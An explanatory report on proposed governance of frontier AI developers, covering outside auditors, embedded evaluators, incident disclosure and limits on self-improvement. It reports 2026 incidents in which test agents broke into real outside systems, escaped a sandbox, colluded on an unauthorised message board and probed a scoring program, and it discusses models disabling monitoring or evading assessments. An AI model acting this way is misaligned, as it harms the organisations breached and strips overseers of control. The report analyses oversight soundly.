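# Proposed governance constraints on advanced AI: independent oversight, disclosure of failures, limits on self-improvement and limits in elections

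## What is being proposed, and what prompted it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. The first American laws on these models dealt mainly with transparency, requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report the most serious incidents. During 2026, legislators, researchers and some of the companies themselves sought further constraints, especially after several developers admitted that summer that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Their proposals cover oversight by outsiders, compulsory disclosure of failures, limits on AI that improves AI, and restrictions on AI in elections.

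Independent oversight means that people who do not answer to a company's management check its models and conduct. In an audit, an outside body determines whether the company meets a stated rule or its own commitments. Some proposals add compulsory testing by a government agency or a licensed firm. A newer idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The concern is that a dangerous model could be released because the only people who examined it had a release date to meet. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, included all of these ideas among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company backing away from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public.

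Compulsory disclosure would oblige a developer to tell the authorities, the people affected or the public when its systems fail. In this debate, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, though each law defines which incidents must be reported. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If a developer stays silent, an organisation may not know that a model has been inside its systems, and so cannot change its passwords or warn its customers. A rival developer that runs tests on the same faulty set-up also has no reason to look for the fault. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) lists public disclosure of serious incidents among Amodei's principles, under the heading of risk assessment.

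In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. In full RSI, a model would design and build its successor with almost no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full RSI does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but that AI already speeds up the work. The company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The fear is that people could lose control of AI. If a flaw passes from one model to the next, and new models arrive faster than people can examine them, nobody may be able to correct it. Proposed limits range from a fixed waiting period after training, during which a company may not use a new model to make future models more capable, to an outright ban. Some researchers doubt the premise. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of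 Technology quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the companies "are all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

Restrictions on AI in elections address how people use finished models, and they stem from a worry that predates the incidents of 2026. A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, image or video of a real person saying or doing something they did not. A convincing deepfake of a candidate, posted two days before a vote, can mislead people before anyone has time to correct it. Chatbots raise a different problem because they can argue with voters one at a time, where opponents and reporters cannot see. The usual proposals would ban deepfakes or require labels on them, and would limit what AI systems may do for a campaign. These rules would apply to campaigns, advertisers and platforms as much as to developers, and they would directly affect political speech.

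### From training to release

The proposals apply at different stages of a model's development and use, starting with training. A model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. This can take months and a vast number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. Lawmakers sometimes set a compute threshold, a number of operations that triggers legal duties. The developer then trains the model further on tasks such as repairing software. A program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. By this point the model often works as an agent, which means that it carries out long series of steps with real tools, such as a web browser, without a person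 approving each step.

Testing overlaps with training and continues up to release. Developers want to know the worst that a model could do, so for some tests they switch off the protections that the public version will have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this is done to measure what the underlying model can do, and that it is safe only if the test is properly contained. Developers contain the test in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the systems around it. In one common exercise, "capture the flag", testers hide a piece of information on a simulated machine and the model has to break in and fetch it.

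A company's staff may start using a model long before the public can. Use inside the company that made the model, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, help build the next model. If full recursive self-improvement (RSI) happens, it will happen during internal deployment, where customers can't see it. The last step is release, when the public gets access, usually with filters that block dangerous requests and with monitoring for misuse.

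A rule that applies only at release therefore does not cover most of this. The clearest case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to a combination of models under internal test, including a research prototype it never intended to release. No release rule would have applied to that prototype. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, conclude that the law must also cover research, development and testing, because the danger arose in those stages, before any third party had access to the models.

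Amodei's position has moved in this direction within eighteen months. In 2025 he supported only transparency laws because, as he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), rules written before the risks were clear might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. By June 2026, when that essay appeared, he wanted mandatory testing modelled on aviation's, with a power to block or reverse a model's release. His November principles also cover an earlier stage, with risk assessment of internal training and use.

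### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main cases in which a company's own model reached real outside systems without authorisation. A dash means that neither the company's statement nor the press reports discussed here give the date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
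| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: an unnamed website | — | — | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta: an unnamed outside service | — | — (its testing contractor told it) | 5 August | The Information, then Meta the same day |
| Google: Gemini | — | — | By 24 September | Google |

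Hugging Face disclosed the breach itself in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know whose agent it was and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after that notice, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at ten days, counting from the weekend of the attack.

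The delay looks more like ignorance than concealment. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the company's side from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 20 July, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two investigations concerned the same event. Willison also describes an earlier warning on 4 July, a week before the attack, when agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal systems and staff closed the hole that the agents were using. A duty to report near misses would be relevant to this kind of episode. Detailed accounts followed on 26 August, when OpenAI published 37 pages and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood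 Research, published 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

The Medicare case is harder to excuse. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to date the delays fairly precisely. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, during a review of old runs. At least 29 more passed before the company told the agency responsible, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 days of delay. Agency staff opened the email a day late, and Prime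 Minister Albanese's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. When Albanese announced the breach, he complained that OpenAI had been slow and also wanted to know why government systems had missed it, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

Anthropic found its incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, a review it began two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Within a day it had identified six runs in which a model had entered the real systems of three organisations. On 27 July it told its testing contractor and began contacting the organisations, and it published its findings three days later. Anthropic moved quickly once it began the review, but the earliest break-in dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

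The contractor was Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A misconfiguration had left its test environment, which was supposed to be sealed, open to the internet. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test because the test's fictional target had the same name as the site. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A day later Meta confirmed its own incident, after the news site The Information had published the story, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The same article reports that Irregular attributed the incident to the fault Anthropic had already described. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during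 testing*, by Griffin and Metz, reports that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

Google's entry in the table has much less evidence behind it. Jose and Thomas name Gemini, Google's family of models, among the rivals whose developers have disclosed agents accessing external systems, but they give no date or description. The table also doesn't cover every incident. MacCarthy and Beier cite a press report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong, though that figure gives little indication of how many caused harm.

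The record makes a fairly persuasive case for disclosure. Most victims did not detect the intrusions, so they depended on the developer to tell them. OpenAI's admission in July also led directly to Anthropic's search, which resulted in another report. A defender of voluntary disclosure could fairly point out that all of this happened without a new law. But the voluntary system also produced the Medicare delay, and in Meta's case a press leak came before the company's statement.

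The evidence for outside oversight is less clear-cut, because Irregular was an outside tester and its error made possible the break-ins at three developers. Hiring an independent firm does not make a test safe, and a law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities will lead to more accidents of this kind unless containment also improves. Anthropic agrees about containment and wants test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system in which its models run.

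People also disagree about what kind of failures these were. Anthropic classes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its makers intend. Its prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one case an older model continued after recognising that its target was real; the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. The Hugging Face attack does not fit this account well, because the models there found their own way out of a closed environment. MacCarthy and Beier call that behaviour misaligned and argue that a sufficiently capable model might escape from the best sandbox anyone can now build. Better test procedures and prompt reporting would help a great deal if carelessness explains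 most of these failures, but not if MacCarthy and Beier are right, in which case the argument for slowing development is stronger.

### The range of positions

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, is at the self-policing end of the range of proposals. It asks AI companies to submit to some outside scrutiny but does not compel them. MacCarthy and Beier see a prisoner's dilemma in any such arrangement, because each company presses ahead rather than risk losing the race for good by slowing down alone.

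Others want the law to set the pace of AI development. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes "pacing" as deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities to gain time for other precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei also wants the law to set the pace, but he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

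A third group considers that too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September to pause advanced development and ban superintelligent AI, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that Sanders' office gave the summer's incidents as the reason. Representative Ro Khanna wants to outlaw self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The companies' conduct lends his criticism some support, since *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept releasing their most advanced models while promising to pace the work.

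Opponents of new rules point first to competition with China. President Trump has argued that strict regulation could slow American progress and let China close the gap, InfoCom reports. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the plan "too blunt" in an opinion piece covered by CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who doesn't fit clearly into any of these groups, considered the Medicare breach a serious escalation. But he told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

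## Who would oversee AI companies, and with what powers?

No US federal statute requires a company to get outside approval before it trains or deploys a frontier model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

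Proposals for stronger oversight differ in who appoints and funds the overseer, what the overseer may see and publish, and whether it may stop training or release. To compare them, suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants its engineers to use it on the company's own systems. An assessor has watched the model switch off monitoring software during tests and considers the model unsafe. The managers think the tests were unrealistic and want to go ahead.

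The table compares six arrangements. California's SB 813, under which the state approves private auditors, is already law, and so is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. The White House Accord is voluntary, and companies also choose whether to admit embedded evaluators, as some have begun to do. An industry-run regulator and a public agency with power to block models are still proposals. A dash means the accounts discussed here do not settle the point.

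| Arrangement | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | What it may see | May it publish? | May it stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | — | Enough to assess the company's controls | — | No |
| California SB 813 | The company, from auditors the state has approved | The company, at market rates | Whatever the company agrees to show | Its methods, every year; no duty to publish findings | No |
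| Embedded evaluators (Amodei's September plan) | The company | — | Offices, systems and internal risk assessments | Yes, within confidentiality and security limits | No |
| Industry regulator like FINRA | The regulator, which a public agency supervises | Member companies, through fees | Members' records | Yes, its disciplinary decisions | Indirectly, by suspending or expelling a member |
| Public agency (Amodei's November framework) | The government | — | Risk assessments, models and confidential safety material | — | Yes, both |
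| European Commission | The Commission | The public | Documents, models and source code | Within confidentiality rules | Release in the EU |

### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page Accord with Trump on 29 September, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

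The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes an accord in which each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. The company also agrees to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

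The coverage of training is a strength, since the developer in the example has not released its model. But the outside auditor's task is narrow. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company intends to review one in every hundred of its agents' sessions and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if one in a hundred is far too few.

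The company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The signatories agreed instead to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. In the example, the assessor could take the objection to the board committee, and the directors could overrule the managers if they found it convincing. If they did not, the assessor would have no one else to appeal to under the Accord.

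Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract or a law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that lied about its audits might face a case, but only after the deception. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework in many ways a positive step but found that it left questions unanswered. The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

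### Auditors with a state's approval

California is trying to create a supply of trustworthy AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to do this on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations".

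Under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. It must consider whether an auditor is free of the assessed company's control and how the auditor handles conflicts of interest. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors that account for problems such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

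These provisions address an old weakness of auditing. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the client, even when the fee is fixed. Under SB 813, the company can still switch to a more lenient auditor. The risk of losing the state's designation gives auditors a reason to be strict, but only if the agency examines how they behave.

A larger limitation is that the law explicitly makes hiring an auditor voluntary. It also gives auditors no right of access, so they see only what the company agrees to show them. Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to include their findings about particular companies. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these reports.

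Legislators also narrowed the bill's definition of an audit. An earlier version included an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final version covers only the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Because California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and put it into practice, an auditor could still check whether a company follows its framework.

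In the example, the managers could have avoided the argument by not hiring the assessor. Once they had hired one, they could still read the report and carry on as before. The report would matter mainly if the model later did harm and somebody sued. Under SB 813, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case, though it does not decide the outcome. A favourable audit might therefore help a company in court, which gives it some reason to commission one, but a company that expects an unfavourable audit has a reason not to.

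Illinois SB 315 removes that choice by requiring annual audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists it among the state transparency bills that Anthropic had backed before Amodei began asking for more. Because the audits are compulsory, a company cannot respond to a strict auditor by going without one. But an annual audit is better at catching bad habits than at catching problems with a particular model, because a company can train a model, use it internally for several months and replace it between two audits. The auditor in the example might not hear about the disputed model until the engineers had finished with it.

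### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to detect problems sooner. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give these outside assessors continuing access to their offices, systems and internal risk assessments. NDTV Profit reports that the assessors would investigate incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could publish their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, and Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

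An embedded evaluator would probably be the first outsider to learn of the model in the example, perhaps while it was still in training. The evaluator could argue with the engineers, warn the directors and, if they all disagreed, tell the public. Bad publicity can hurt a company that markets itself as careful, but the managers could still go ahead. The exceptions for confidentiality also matter, because the company may want to keep secret the details that would persuade other experts. When METR assessed Anthropic's AI research in November, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

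Amodei modeled his embedded evaluators on bank supervision, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on his plan. But bank supervisors work quite differently from the evaluators in his September plan. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, keeps examiners at the largest national banks year-round. The banks pay for this through fees to the agency, but they don't choose their examiners. The examiners can see almost everything and keep most of it confidential, partly because news that a bank is in trouble can cause its customers to withdraw their money all at once. If a bank refuses to give up an unsafe practice, the agency can order it to stop.

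So voluntary evaluators at AI companies may go public, which bank examiners can rarely do, but unlike examiners they have no agency with legal powers to call on. Amodei's November framework would close part of this gap by requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators, either from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) quotes their proposed duty, to "independently assess whether the company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate". This is broader than the evaluators' task under the Accord, because they could find a control inadequate even if it works exactly as the company intended.

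Independent evaluators are hard to find in such a small field. Hot Air argues that qualified evaluators belong to the same safety movement as Anthropic's founders and share funding and personal ties with them, so compulsory evaluation would give Anthropic's associates influence over its competitors. Much of the article is insinuation, and a shared background does not prove that an evaluator would favour anyone. But the concern is reasonable, because few people outside the companies understand frontier training, and many of those who do have worked for a developer, taken its money or might want a job there. Having the government choose and pay the evaluators would remove the most direct financial conflict, but it would not increase the number of experts.

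### A regulator run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, favours an industry-run regulator modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private, non-profit body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects their firms. It can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules, and it publishes its disciplinary decisions. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, and their fees fund it. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

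This arrangement has practical advantages for AI. A body funded by rich companies could offer salaries that a government department cannot, and it could rewrite a technical rule faster than Congress could amend a law. Unlike under the Accord, a company could not leave when a rule became inconvenient, provided that membership were compulsory.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker on the number of firms overseen. FINRA oversees more than 3,000, so it can risk offending any one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. In a body with five large members, each would supply a big share of the budget and much of the expertise, and a rule that seriously hurt one of them might never pass. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. Amodei's September essay raised this problem for cooperation between companies in general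 and suggested that governments might grant limited exemptions for safety.

Such a regulator could stop the model in the example only if its rules allowed it to. If the members had agreed that nobody may use a model internally over an assessor's objection, the regulator could suspend a company that did so. But the companies would be writing that rule for themselves, and each wants to use its newest models. The public agency above the regulator would therefore need the power to impose rules the members did not want, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can with FINRA.

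### The European Commission

The Commission already has strong powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for their developers in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access can extend to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

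These powers are designed mainly for models on the market. The AI Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Its explanatory recitals also exclude a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Engineers' use of a new model to write experimental code could well fall outside the Act.

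The Commission would have a counter-argument if the engineers' work went into a product on sale in Europe. The Act also requires the makers of the most capable models to deal with serious risks from development, sale and use. If the company later released the same model in the EU, the Commission could ask how it had handled those risks, and could take the model off the market if it had handled them badly enough. By then the engineers might have been using it for months. The Commission would have much less power over a developer that kept the model in an American office and never sold it in Europe.

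### An agency that can block a model

Amodei's November framework would apply directly to the model in the example. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and again before its own staff began to use it. Reason quotes his requirement that the assessment cover "alignment, monitoring, and security risks", meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend, whether they would notice if it did not, and whether somebody could steal it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, for loss of control and for other threats to national security. Hot Air adds that the testers would also try to breach the defences around the model's weights and the company's algorithmic secrets. Embedded evaluators would check that the documented safeguards worked in practice. The framework also includes a waiting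 period before a new model may help build its successors.

The government could use this information to block a model's release, internal use or further training if the model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". It could also block a model without showing that harm is close. An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each. If a model reached a threshold and the company had not met the requirements, the agency could stop the company from training or using the model, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. For instance, an agency might let a company run a model that can find unknown flaws in common software only on computers with exceptional protection against theft.

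The two grounds would require different evidence. To show that a risk is unacceptable, the assessor in the example would have to argue that a model that disabled monitoring in a test is likely to do the same in real work, which the managers already dispute. Under a threshold, the agency might require any model with certain hacking abilities to run under monitoring that the model has repeatedly failed to disable. Any dispute would then be about the model's abilities and whether it has failed to disable the monitoring, both of which people can test. The threshold power seems more workable, although much depends on whether anyone can write good thresholds in advance.

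Measurement is a weak point. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that powerful models may evade assessments. A dangerous model could then appear to be below the threshold. Blocking training is harder still, because an agency cannot test a model that does not exist yet. It would have to rely on forecasts or examine partly trained versions. In the essay, Amodei described a system of checkpoints along these lines, in which a model that reached a set level of ability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties. He prefers this to limits on computing power, which he thinks companies could get around more easily.

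The agency would also need enough staff. According to Hot Air, Amodei suggests giving the role to the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) examined a weaker federal design that would require NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. IST concluded that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If an agency could block releases and had no deadline, slow reviews would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. IST also questioned whether licensed private testers are the best choice. It argued that, with so few companies to examine, government assessors could be quicker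 and more independent than a private industry that does not exist yet.

Critics also dispute which companies the rules should cover. Hot Air objects that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress applies to models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and, according to Hot Air, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. That threshold alone could cover many smaller developers, but The Decoder reports that the framework Anthropic published in June covers only companies that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted an annual review of these criteria and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability.

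Some scholars would base regulation on the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a model's training compute soon becomes a poor guide to its danger, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They point to finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the firm because risky products change too quickly to regulate one at a time. Embedded evaluators fit this approach well because they can watch how a company trains, tests and guards all its models, without waiting for one to cross a numerical threshold.

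Critics of such oversight worry about how a government would use the power to block models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that Amodei does not define "unacceptable risk". It also says that the Trump administration has already blocked models, including Anthropic's, after the company disagreed with it about how the government used its technology. An agency with a legal veto could punish a company for its politics and give safety as the reason. Amodei answers that decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The history that Reason describes shows that officials may abuse such a power, but they acted without the statute that Amodei wants. Published criteria with a right of appeal would give a company more to rely on in court, though the criteria would have to be quite specific to offer much protection.

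Others doubt that the framework would constrain the companies enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He expects that a developer could meet the legal requirements with a report that revealed little, and he says Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another that it takes more seriously. Embedded evaluators could help by comparing the report with what they see inside the company. The Khanna and Sanders–Casar bills would also involve public agencies, but to enforce bans.

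Amodei would also keep the courts as a check. InfoCom reports that a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if it had followed every safety rule. This liability gives managers a reason to listen to an assessor they could legally ignore. It works less well for the worst accidents, because the damage might exceed what a company could pay.

Under the November framework, the assessor in the example could take the evidence to the agency, and the agency could order the company not to use the model. A statute would still have to settle whether the company could use the model during an investigation and appeal, which might last for months. A company free to use the model during that time could finish much of the work it wanted the model for. If the company had to stop as soon as an assessor objected, one mistaken or biased assessor could delay its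 work by months. An objection could instead trigger a short suspension that lapses unless the agency confirms it. This would limit both risks, but only if the agency had the staff to decide quickly.

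## How well has outside oversight worked so far?

Most of these arrangements are too new to have a track record. The fullest evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, and it spent much of 2026 examining the developers themselves. METR has no legal powers and sees only what a company agrees to show it. Its work therefore shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates, and what happens when they disagree with the company.

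In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that misaligned AI agents posed inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to the evaluators' conclusions.

A more critical review followed in May. Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models are. Its February report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".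 METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it that the risk was low. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. In this case, an outside reader caught a mistake that the company's own staff had missed, and the company had a reason to fix it.

METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring program operated, rather than to steal the answers. That explanation is more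 credible coming from METR than from OpenAI, which had an interest in how people understood the attack. But METR was investigating more than six weeks after the events, and its findings could only help prevent future attacks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its next project. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

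Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and records of how efficient its training methods had become. The passages quoted by thezvi also mention headcount, the volume of code that staff produced, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which did not cover particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI development met the evaluators often and helped with the data. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

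The unreleased models were important because outsiders had no other way to study them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try these models. Its information about them came from Anthropic's records and staff.

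METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score devised by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Ability has no natural unit, so somebody has to decide whether two hard tasks are as far apart as two easy ones. If the hard tasks are further apart, recent progress looks faster. When METR varied such assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1,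 which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which raises a further doubt. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. But the newest unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

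METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Much of research consists of deciding which question to pursue, and the gains may be smaller there.

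METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low. These include signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and evidence that the index sometimes understates real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

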